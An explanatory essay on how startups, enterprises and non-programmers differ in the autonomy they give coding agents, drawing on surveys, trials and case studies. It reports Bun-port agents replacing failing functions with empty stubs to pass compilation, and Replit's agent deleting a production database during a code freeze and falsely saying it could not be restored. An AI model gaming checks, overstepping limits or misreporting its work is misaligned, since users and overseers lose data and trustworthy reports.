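Auto mode may have reduced autonomy for some engineers at Gusto, which sells software to small businesses. Anthropic reports that constant prompts were pushing them toward bypassing permission checks entirely, and Gusto adopted auto mode as a security upgrade. About 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one action that the automated check denied. Whether auto mode loosens control depends on what people did before, and engineers may quietly ignore a strict official policy. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, still switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each of the agent's actions by hand.

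Adobe is by far the largest of the four companies, but its example covers a single team, which keeps pricing and promotional pages current in more than 90 countries. The team's agent builds and checks pages in auto mode, then submits finished pull requests to engineers for review.

League may be a better test of the caution argument, because it had the kind of slow security reviews the argument is about. Yet Anthropic says that AI writes roughly 98% of League's code and that League rolled out Claude company-wide in less than three months. But like JetBrains' figures, the 98% figure measures who wrote the code, not how freely the agent ran.

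### Controls that make longer runs acceptable

In these cases the companies built controls first and then let the agents run longer. Gusto routes the agent's connections to other systems through a proxy that inspects prompts and restricts which tools the agent can use. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of what agents do) would be very dangerous. He attributes the company's confidence to having those records and fairly standard workflows.

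The reasoning is that a permission prompt is one of several ways to prevent harm. If an agent works in an isolated copy of the project, has credentials for only the systems it needs and leaves a complete log, its mistakes do limited damage and somebody can trace them, so the company gives up less protection by removing the prompts. Salapa proposes a version of this for large firms, in which the agent gets one narrowly scoped credential for each system and the model composes whatever requests it needs within that scope. Because the credential limits access, the company doesn't have to approve each operation, and the same agent can run on a schedule with nobody present. His proposal covers office work in general, and he offers no measurements of how it performs.

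Enterprises can afford better controls than startups, which complicates the risk-tolerance view. A proxy that takes two engineers three months to build is a small expense for a company with 800 engineers and probably too expensive for one with four. A cautious enterprise could therefore let its agents run longer without interruption than a startup does, with a lower chance of serious damage.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little sign that individual developers work this way. They compared how much autonomy people gave agents in various activities with the safeguards they used, and none of the 110 pairs showed a significant association. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action, the opposite of what the caution argument predicts. Their employers'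 controls may make each approval prompt less important, or these developers may be heavier users. Developers may also not know about restrictions that a security team set up, so the survey could miss the company controls that matter most here.

### Large companies' adoption

Large companies are deploying agents despite their caution. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents, conducted from May to June 2026. Among those at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. For coding agents specifically, the share was 31% at the larger organizations and about two in ten overall.

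These figures fit the idea that large companies can spread the fixed cost of controls over more people, but larger budgets would explain them just as well. They also measure how widely a company has deployed agents rather than how much autonomy it gives them, so a company that requires approval for every command can count as scaling. The "smaller" category is a poor stand-in for startups because it includes an established manufacturer with $900 million in revenue. Many respondents were senior executives, who may know that their company has a coding agent but not how engineers use it.

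### A company that changed its priorities

If risk tolerance decides how closely people check agents' work, a company that starts to reward speed should check less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company, an anonymous mid-sized firm that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

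By April 2026 the number of pull requests per active developer had risen 2.09 times over its level in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Human review became less common and less thorough:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
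| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. It presumably had much the same customers and obligations as a year earlier, so the amount of human checking at an enterprise can change a good deal while it remains the same kind of company.

The share of changes that get reviewed can fall even as people review more of them. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. If 68% of the larger total got a human review, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. The company may have run out of reviewers rather than decided that it could tolerate more risk. Either way, it accepted the outcome when it could have, for example, held changes back until somebody had time to read them.

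The study offers some evidence that people examine AI-written code more strictly. After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments, adjusted for size, than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They were no less likely to get a human review. However, the changes labeled as AI-authored may be more complex, which would attract more discussion whoever wrote them.

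The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. They consider the company an unusually favorable case because it was enthusiastic about AI from the start and did not limit AI spending. They had no comparable company without a mandate, so better models and growing familiarity could explain part of the shift in review. They also did not record permission settings or the length of unattended runs, so the study is about review more than autonomy.

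Data from many organizations suggest that review habits also differ between people who work under the same rules. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organizations with notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI involvement. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people produced most of it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, when the study found no detectable AI-written pull requests. An organization's risk tolerance can't easily explain such differences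 between colleagues, unless the organization gives its most productive people more freedom.

### What is known about startups

The argument about startups rests more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence of what founders do. The surveys that compare companies by size are a poor test of it, because size doesn't indicate how close a company is to running out of money or who takes the blame for a fault. Augment Code groups its respondents by number of engineers, and McKinsey groups them by revenue. A small, profitable consultancy with demanding clients could have more reason for caution than a large company that needs to catch up with a competitor.

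PrescriberPoint, which makes technology for medical professionals, is the size of a startup, with 40 employees, 15 of them in engineering. Its engineers have stopped writing code entirely, according to Swarmia's customer story *How PrescriberPoint fixed their fundamentals before going full agentic*. This seems to support the idea that small companies delegate freely, but the company works in healthcare, where a fault can matter a great deal. Its head of product engineering, John Harbison, also describes making sure the foundations were solid before building on them with AI, which sounds more like Garner Health's preparation than like a founder skipping checks to save time. Swarmia sells the software the team used to examine those foundations, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize them.

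## The view that the codebase decides

PrescriberPoint put its existing code in order before letting agents write most of the new code. This suggests that the groups may differ because the state of their code limits how much an agent can safely do alone. On this view, startups and hobbyists give agents a lot of freedom because they mostly write new code, and enterprises give less because they mostly change old code. On the risk-tolerance view, an engineer who leaves a bank for a startup will give the agent more freedom. If the codebase view is right, she will also do so if she stays at the bank and starts a new project.

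### One change in two codebases

Old code is hard to change partly because much of what a person needs to know is not written in it. The only person who knows why an odd-looking line is there, or which other system depends on it, may have left. The code may also have live users, who notice mistakes before the engineers do.

In an invented example, two people give an agent the same instruction. Their software writes dates day first, so 03/04/2026 means April 3, and a new American customer wants the month first.

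The first developer has a week-old, 2,000-line prototype. The agent finds the one function that formats dates, changes it, loads the page and stops. If it made a mistake, she sees a wrong date the next time she opens the page.

The second person works on a ten-year-old payments system. The agent finds a similar function and changes it, and the tests for the web pages pass. But the function also writes a file that a partner bank reads every night, and nothing in the code mentions the bank. The bank's program still reads the day before the month. If the change goes live on April 1, the program reads that day's payments as dated January 4. It accepts wrong dates without an error on 11 of the first 12 days (April 4 reads the same either way) and first rejects a file on April 13, because there is no thirteenth month.

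| | Week-old prototype | Ten-year-old payments system |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can see | All the code, and everything that uses the date | The company's own code, but not the bank's program or the agreement about the file |
| What a test can cover | The whole program, by opening the page | The company's pages and functions, and the file only if somebody wrote a test for its format |
| Who a mistake harms | The developer, for a few minutes | Customers, the bank, and the staff who correct the payments |

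An unattended agent is therefore more likely to make errors in the payments system than in the prototype, and those errors do more damage. The payments engineer also knows things that the agent can't find out, so it is worth her time to have the agent stop and ask, whereas stopping to ask gains almost nothing in the prototype.

Some evidence supports the part of this argument about unwritten knowledge. Robbes and colleagues describe a study by Kumar and colleagues, who observed 19 developers using Cursor. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked project-specific knowledge, and developers who supplied that knowledge had more success. Those who handed over a whole task at once did worse than those who split it up.

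The premise that startups write new code and enterprises change old code is plausible as a rough generalization. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) cites an industry estimate that AI wrote almost all the code at roughly a quarter of recent startups backed by Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. Those codebases are presumably new. But enterprises start new projects too, and some hobbyists contribute to open-source software that is older than most startups.

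### What METR found on established projects

For a while, the best-known evidence that AI struggles with mature code was a randomized trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

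That result is now mainly of historical interest. The trial used tools from early 2025, and Robbes and colleagues note that developers worked with them interactively instead of letting them run autonomously. The trial also focused mostly on established projects, so it offered no real comparison with new code.

METR (2026) has since reported on a second experiment, which started in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. With AI, tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

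METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took.

The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. If agents do better on new code, this group should have gained more from AI, but its measured gain was smaller. This is very weak evidence against the codebase view, because the two intervals overlap heavily and METR did not break the results down by project maturity. The change among the original developers is more informative, though only 10 of them returned. They went from 19% slower to about 18% faster in under a year,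 presumably on much the same projects. The tools may therefore have been a large part of why mature code was difficult for AI in early 2025, though neither experiment measured autonomy.

### How new code becomes harder to change

A young project may not stay easy for long if agents write much of it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 GitHub projects that had added configuration files for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much the adopters changed after adoption with how much the other projects changed over the same months. This removes trends that affected both groups, provided that the two would otherwise have developed alike.

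In the first month, adopters added an estimated three to five times as many lines of code as they would have without Cursor. This gain disappeared after two months, but other increases lasted. A standard score for how hard code is to understand rose by about 42%, although the paper's discussion section gives 25% without explaining the difference. Warnings from a tool that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%.

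The warnings seem to have increased mostly because there was more code. But complexity rose by about 9% even after the researchers adjusted for code size, which suggests that the code written with Cursor was itself harder to follow.

He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's boost to output, far more than it actually rose. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool, but they can't tell from the data how long anyone kept using it.

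The typical project in this sample was about 17 months old with three contributors, which is closer to a startup's or hobbyist's codebase than to an enterprise's. Heavy agent use may therefore give young projects some of the difficulties of old ones within months. But the study does not compare young projects with old ones or record how much autonomy users gave the agent. It also covers a period when Cursor's agent features were new, since Cursor made them the default only in February 2025.

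### Adoption by age and size

Older projects show less agent use and larger projects show more, though people often treat age and size together as maturity. Robbes and colleagues sorted the projects in their GitHub study into tenths by age and by size. They found traces of agents in the files of 26% of the youngest tenth, which were about a year old or less, 14% of the next tenth, and 8% of the oldest, which were at least 11 years old. By size, the share rose from 7% of the projects with the fewest lines of code to 16% of those with more than about 322,000 lines.

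The age pattern fits the codebase view, but a simpler explanation is that it may come more from when a project started than from how difficult its code is. The founders of a project that began in 2025 could set up an agent on the first day, while the maintainers of an older project had to change how they already worked.

The share of commits made with an agent also gives the codebase view limited support. Among projects that had adopted agents, the youngest tenth tended to include more projects where agents assisted over 20% of commits, but age made little difference among the rest. If unwritten rules and hidden dependencies build up over time and hold agents back, the share should keep falling as projects get older.

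Larger projects had a smaller share of agent-assisted commits, but having more contributors could alone produce this, as the section on usage data explains. Some large projects still use agents heavily. In the tenth of projects with the most code, more than 5% of the adopters passed the 20% mark.

Robbes and colleagues also measured how much written guidance projects gave their agents, such as instruction files that describe conventions and how to run the tests. The amount of guidance had almost no correlation with the share of agent-assisted commits (0.1 at best), although writing knowledge down should let agents do more if unwritten knowledge is the main obstacle. Projects may write more guidance where agents have more trouble, which would hide a benefit, and length is a poor measure of whether the guidance covers the right things.

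Neither codebase in the invented example would be in this sample, because the prototype is too small and the payments system's code is private.

### When old code lets an agent run longer

Mature code can also be the safer place to leave an agent alone, because an agent can correct only the mistakes it can detect. Old projects often have thousands of tests and automatic checks that run on every change. Many also declare types, which state what kind of value each piece of data holds, so the computer can reject a mismatch before the program runs. A prototype may have none of this, so an agent can break it and still report success. In the payments example, a test that compared the nightly file with a stored sample would have failed within minutes.

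*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the most striking example, in which Claude ported, or translated, Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and it had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The port took 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner, who created Bun, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

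Bun's test suite was the main check. It was written in TypeScript, so it could run against the Rust version without translation, and it makes over a million individual checks. The Rust compiler, which rejects code that breaks the language's rules, produced a list of about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every batch of changes for faults, seeing only the changed code and not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner merged the result once the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

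Sumner supervised the agents during the 11 days, spending much of the time reading their output. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point, agents told to make the code compile replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do the work. This continued until he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

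Sumner reports that the checks also missed 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust kept a line in the version developers use for debugging but removed it from the finished program, so a feature worked in debugging and failed for users.

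The result still seems good enough for wide use. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 17, according to Sumner. The programmer Willison (2026) inspected a copy in July and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices, although Bun had not yet released it outside its preview channel.

Other projects may not be able to do the same. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making its model look good. He also used a model that was not yet public, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices.

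The bigger problem is that a port is unusually easy to check. The old program defines the right behavior, and the tests already describe much of it. But most work on old systems changes what the program does. If the date format changes in both the web page and the bank's file, tests that expect the old format should fail for both. The agent has to know that the web page's test is out of date and the bank file's test is right, which is the same unwritten knowledge it lacked before. The payments company's tests also can't run the bank's program.

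Speed may also have helped. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite that a team expects to take nine months can easily take 18, because people keep adding features to the old version. An 11-day port mostly avoids this, but an ordinary change to a payments system gets no such benefit.

### Age, size, tests or users

Of the features that people group under a codebase's maturity, test quality is the most likely to determine how long an agent can safely run alone. It is clear why tests would matter, and the Bun port would have been reckless without good ones. But the port is a single case, and neither the Cursor study nor the GitHub study measured test quality. Age seems to matter little after the first year. Size is a better predictor of whether a project has set up an agent than of how much the agent then does.

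A mistake clearly does more harm when more users are exposed to it, but there is less evidence that people check more closely as a result. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each. All five who were working on production software carefully reviewed every change, but so did four of the eight working on personal, open-source or exploratory projects.

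Those nine were all working within their own expertise, while the other four were working outside theirs. Three of the four let the agent drive the implementation and did not necessarily read its code, though they closely watched its decisions and the program's output. The fourth did the main work himself. With so few people, and nobody working on unfamiliar production code, Huang and colleagues can't separate the effect of users from that of familiarity. Still, the pattern suggests that the developer's relation to the code matters as well as the code itself.

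If tests matter most, the usual contrast between new and old code could be misleading. An enterprise with a thoroughly tested ten-year-old system could reasonably let an agent run for hours, while a startup with no tests would have to keep watching the agent. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who used more safeguards did not report giving agents more autonomy, so good tests may make long runs safe without leading people to use them more often.

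## The view that skill decides, and whether non-programmers accept code unseen

Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers, and those who did not necessarily read the agent's code were all working outside their own expertise. Non-programmers are in that position on every project. Skill may therefore also explain the differences between groups, if people check what they can and leave the rest to the agent. On this view, the bank engineer would keep much the same habits at a startup or on a new project, and an accountant at the same bank wouldn't learn to review code just because the employer is cautious.

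### What someone who can't read code can check

In an invented example, a parent with no programming training asks an agent to build a page where families can sign up children for a football club. She opens the page, fills in the form and sees the entry appear in her list. The birth dates are in the wrong format, so she asks the agent to fix them, and it does.

The page also has a fault she hasn't noticed. Each confirmation's web address ends in a number, and anyone who changes the number can read another child's details. A programmer who read the code could see that it never checks who is requesting the page. The parent would find the fault only if she thought to change the number, and people who think of that usually know something about how websites go wrong.

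Wanting to be careful wouldn't help her much. She could ask the agent whether the page is safe, but she couldn't judge the answer. If the agent asked for permission to run a shell command, she would have no good reason to accept or refuse. In practice she could only run the program and ask again. This is a strong argument because it doesn't assume that non-programmers are lazy or too trusting.

Some research supports this view. Fawzy and colleagues cite a study in which people without formal training often could not reliably detect errors in AI-generated code, even after an explicit warning. Their earlier paper, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), describes a study by Feldman and Anderson in which non-programmers produced basic programs but struggled to explain what they wanted and to verify that the code was correct.

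However, review includes testing as well as reading, and the parent did test her page. Because she didn't read the code, she may miss faults that she wouldn't think to test for. How much this separates her from a professional depends on how well non-programmers test and how often professionals read the code.

### What 162 vibe coders reported

Fawzy and colleagues made the most direct comparison, surveying 162 people through Prolific in February 2026. The sample had equal numbers of non-programmers, novices who had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and people with professional or academic programming experience. All of them said they vibe coded, but the survey's definition, unlike the usual one, allowed for reading the code.

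Respondents rated statements about their habits from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median answers.

| Statement, paraphrased | Non-programmers | Novices | Professionals | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI writes most or all of the code, with little intervention from me | 4 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| I refine the code with the AI through dialogue | 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
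| I give the AI detailed context | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |

The differences are modest, with experience group accounting for about 8% of the variation in answers to the first statement and less for the others. Median answers differed most on giving up on code that people can't understand, which fits the argument about the parent and her sign-up page.

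A separate question covered how often people check AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals answered "always", and about 45% of novices answered "often". Non-programmers tended to report checking less often. They were the only group in which anyone answered "never", though this doesn't show that non-programmers as a group never check.

The groups differed on how often they check but not on whether they run code without checking it first, possibly because people mean different things by checking. For a professional, it may mean reading the changed lines before running them. The parent checks by running the page, so she could honestly disagree that she runs code "without checking it first". In that case, the groups would differ in what they looked at despite their matching medians of 2. The answers can't settle this, because Fawzy and colleagues did not observe what anyone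 did.

The survey's eligibility rules may also have narrowed the gap between non-programmers and professionals. They excluded professionals who read all the code and avoid vibe coding, leaving those most likely to work as non-programmers do.

Fawzy and colleagues then modelled three of the answers (prompting again, giving up, and how often people check), accounting for weekly hours of vibe coding, how long people had been doing it, and weekly hours of coding without it. With these measures of experience included, group membership no longer predicted any of the three answers.

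Skill may still matter, because the groups differ greatly in how much they code without AI. Of the non-programmers, 46% never did, while about half of the professionals did so for 11 hours a week or more. Each step up the scale for coding without AI raised the odds of more frequent checking by about 15% (interval 1% to 31%), so the odds would roughly double over the five steps from bottom to top. People who had vibe coded for longer, or who did more of it each week, did not report checking noticeably more often. Practice at ordinary programming therefore seems to matter more than whether somebody counts as a professional. Group membership could still have an additional effect. In the model's estimate, professionals' odds of more frequent checking were 40% above those of non-programmers, but the interval ran from 17% lower to 134% higher.

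The survey provides little evidence about autonomy in coding agents. About 75% of respondents used ChatGPT, while among non-programmers only 5.6% (three people) used Claude and 1.9% (one person) used Cursor. For most respondents, "little intervention" therefore probably describes a chat rather than an unattended agent run. Non-programmers were also more likely than professionals to vibe code for hobbies (65% against 35%) and less likely to do so for work (28% against 69%), so some of the gap in checking may come from what people were making.

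Fawzy and colleagues' 2025 review collected 518 accounts from 101 blogs, forum posts and similar sources, and found that people frequently skipped testing or left it to the AI. It warned of a new class of vulnerable developers who can build a product but can't debug it. The review is useful for describing how unchecked work happens, but it can't show how common it is, because its rules for choosing sources excluded accounts of experienced developers who supervised the AI critically and did not skip checks. It therefore doesn't support the stronger claim, for which it is sometimes cited, that vibe coders skip checks altogether.

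### Whether skilled people catch more

Giving people code with known faults can reveal behavior that self-reports miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

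Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, and the rate rose with self-rated Python skill:

- 16.7% for beginners
- 39.1% for intermediate programmers
- 57.1% for advanced programmers

The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the beginners' rate is about two catches in 12 tasks. The association with skill was moderate and only just statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In the survey, too, people who had vibe coded for longer did not report checking more often, so using agents a lot may not teach people how to check them.

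Confidence was a poor guide to whether participants had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the fixing. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded, which may mean that they were reading or thinking.

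These results only partly support the view that skill decides. The organizers screened participants for the ability to read at least simple Python, so the study had no non-programmers. Beginners caught a sixth of the hidden defects, and people who can't read code might catch fewer. But participants could also find defects by running the function with well-chosen inputs, which someone who knew the subject could do without reading the code. Advanced programmers still missed more than 40% of the defects, so being able to read code does not mean a person will read it closely enough.

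Catch rates also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. Practice may explain some of the increase, but the increase is about as large as the difference between beginners and intermediate programmers, which suggests that skill alone doesn't determine how closely people check.

### Longer runs for people who know the task

In Anthropic's expertise report, agents did more per prompt for experts than for novices, which seems at first to contradict the idea that the least skilled people give agents the most freedom. In sessions that a model rated as novice, each prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The gap appeared within every kind of work and at every level of task value.

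"Expertise" in this report means knowledge of the task, not the ability to code. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she states exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case. A senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language is a beginner at that task.

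The model rated people's expertise by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they usually corrected the agent or it corrected them. A precise, detailed request also gives the agent more to do before it needs another answer, so precise prompts may produce both the high rating and the long run. The data can't separate the effect of what people know from the effect of how they write prompts. Some of the gap might also come from how long people have used the tool, since experienced users let more actions through automatically.

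Success also rose with expertise. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved their goal and hard evidence supported this, such as a matching commit, passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. The rate was 15% for novice sessions and 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher, so most of the gain came from reaching intermediate skill. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

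Occupation mattered much less. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. Among sessions that produced code, the rates were 34% and 29%. If coding skill mattered most, the gap would probably be wider. In 2025, Huang and colleagues judged that people who aren't professional developers would probably struggle to produce complex software by vibe coding. Anthropic's newer figures are more encouraging, but they cover single sessions, not finished products that need maintenance.

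Three things weaken the comparison between occupations:

- People in other fields who choose Claude Code are probably more technical than their colleagues, so they are a poor sample of non-programmers.
- A session can count as a verified success when nobody has reviewed the code. If the parent thanked the agent and said the sign-up page worked, her session could qualify despite the exposed records.
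- Software engineers commit their work routinely, which would raise their rate even if their results were no better.

The first two make non-programmers look more successful than they are, while the third works the other way.

People can also produce similar code without understanding it equally well. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot while writing the code themselves. Among those who used the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. Such novices may have a working website but be unable to tell whether the next change has broken something.

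### Reconciling the two sets of findings

The survey mostly covers review, while Anthropic's figures measure how much the agent does per instruction. Both findings can be correct, since non-programmers may review less while people who know the task get more unattended work from each prompt.

At the average rates in Anthropic's data, a novice would need 12 prompts for a job of 60 actions and an expert would need five, so the expert gives the agent more autonomy. But many of the novice's prompts may add little control. In an interview before their experiment, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that even a long exchange could be mindless when the follow-ups were mostly "yes," "no," or a report that something hadn't worked.

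A user can also have coding ability without knowing the task, or the reverse. The table shows what the two sets of findings would predict for four kinds of user.

| User | Can read the code | Knows the task | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer working on her own codebase | Yes | Yes | Long runs, with the option of reading the result |
| Senior engineer new to Rust | Partly | No | Shorter runs, with some reading |
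| Accountant specifying a reconciliation script | No | Yes | Long runs, checked by comparing totals |
| Beginner with an unfamiliar task | No | No | Short runs, vague corrections and checks of what is visible |

The accountant's case matters most for the claim about non-programmers. She may spot a wrong total faster than the engineer would, but she would probably miss a script that leaves a password in a file. Nobody has tested these predictions directly. Anthropic compares occupations by success, not by how long the agent runs, and Fawzy and colleagues did not measure how well people knew the subject of their project.

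Social scientists seem similar to the accountant, since they know their subjects well and do not work as software developers. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 of them from February and March. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Anthropic suggests that junior researchers use agents more than senior ones partly because they are more likely to work directly with code and data.

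That would mean familiarity with code still affects who starts using an agent, even among experts in their subject. But the survey measured adoption, not how closely people checked the results. It also counted only command-line tools, so it missed people who used agents only through desktop apps. Many of these researchers write analysis code themselves, so they aren't strictly non-programmers. Anthropic recruited them with an offer of Claude accounts, which probably attracted people who were already interested.

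### App builders that keep the code in the background

Non-programmers often use app builders such as Replit and Lovable, which let them describe an app in a chat and then show them the running product. They can use these tools without looking at the code.

*Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in Replit, where the screen had a chat panel and a live preview but did not display the code by default. One of Replit's two chatbots, the Agent, could set up a whole project and change files from a short request. The other, the Assistant, suggested smaller edits that the user had to approve. Replit's website promised that people could make apps without coding.

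Geng and colleagues gave 19 students an hour each to build a budgeting app in Replit while thinking aloud. Nine came from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. About 64% of their recorded actions involved the running app, 21% were prompts and 7% involved code or logs. Of the actions on the app, 92% tested ordinary use and 2% tested unusual inputs such as negative numbers. None wrote automated tests.

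Skill made some difference. Nine of the ten advanced students read code at some point, compared with four of the nine introductory students. On average, 29% of the introductory students' prompts gave the AI almost no useful information (for example, "it's still not working"), compared with 8% of the advanced students' prompts.

But even the advanced students spent little of their time on the code, so Replit's layout may explain some of the behavior that people attribute to a lack of skill. The study can't separate the two effects, since everyone had to use Replit and the task was a one-hour exercise with no customers. An engineer given the parent's sign-up page in Replit might not have opened the code either, although she would have known how.

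App builders hide the code, but they can limit the damage this might do because they also make many of the technical choices. For *Shift-Up* (2026), a developer used Lovable to build an app from a short description. Lovable generated the interface and put it online within a couple of prompts, but it restricted the developer's choices, and moving the app elsewhere would have meant switching tools. The researchers left it as a prototype. People who can't evaluate technical choices may be better off with fewer of them, if the company behind the tool chooses well.

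Researchers have rarely observed non-programmers at work. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of videos of people programming this way, concluded that expertise was essential, but none of its subjects were non-programmers. The researchers say that non-experts might work in an altogether different way. More recent publications have added little. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources published up to September 2026. Only 58 of the 146 that dealt directly with vibe coding were empirical studies or tool evaluations, and the sources disagreed about how much review the practice involves.

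*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who reviewed an app by testing it. She wrote a specification for a Romanian-language app to manage school trips, had Google AI Studio build it, tested it and got the tool to correct the bugs she found. She could check the app against her specification as well as judge whether it looked right. Google AI Studio still made significant mistakes during the process.

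The paper presents this as proof that the tool can let non-programmers get the apps they need without expert help, but a single success shows only that this is possible. She had also just completed a Google AI course, during which she built more than 20 other artifacts, so she was probably better prepared than most beginners.

Some people also stop being clearly non-programmers. *LearnAI* (2026), a report on a university tutoring program, describes an education student with no coding background who felt overwhelmed when sessions turned to code. Her tutors started her on Lovable, then gradually introduced Claude, a code editor and GitHub. After more than ten sessions, she combined the tools on her own to prepare a conference presentation. It isn't clear how much code she learned to read. But researchers who classified her as a non-programmer at the start might attribute her later habits to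 lack of skill when they came from months of coaching.

### Replit's deleted database

The best-known failure of an app builder happened in July 2025. According to NDTV, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was running a 12-day experiment with Replit when the agent deleted data from his production database, which holds the live app's real records. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change.

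At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Nothing in the system therefore enforced Lemkin's chat instruction or stopped the agent from deleting data. A permission prompt could have helped only if he had recognized what the command would do.

Lemkin could have read every line the agent wrote and still lost the data, because the harm came from an action and not from a fault in the code. That makes the incident weaker evidence in an argument about reading code. A separate production database that the agent couldn't change would have prevented the loss. Professional teams often set this up themselves, while people using an app builder usually depend on the company to do it. Lack of skill therefore matters here mostly because it leaves people reliant on protections they can't see or judge.

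The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). Someone who knows how database backups work would be more likely to doubt such a claim, while someone who doesn't might give up and start again. Lemkin later played down the loss, saying that the data was real but the app was a demo. He still estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work to the incident.

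Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started automatically separating development databases from production ones. He also promised better backups and, according to Tom's Hardware, a planning mode where people could discuss changes without risking their code. These measures work whether or not the user can read code.

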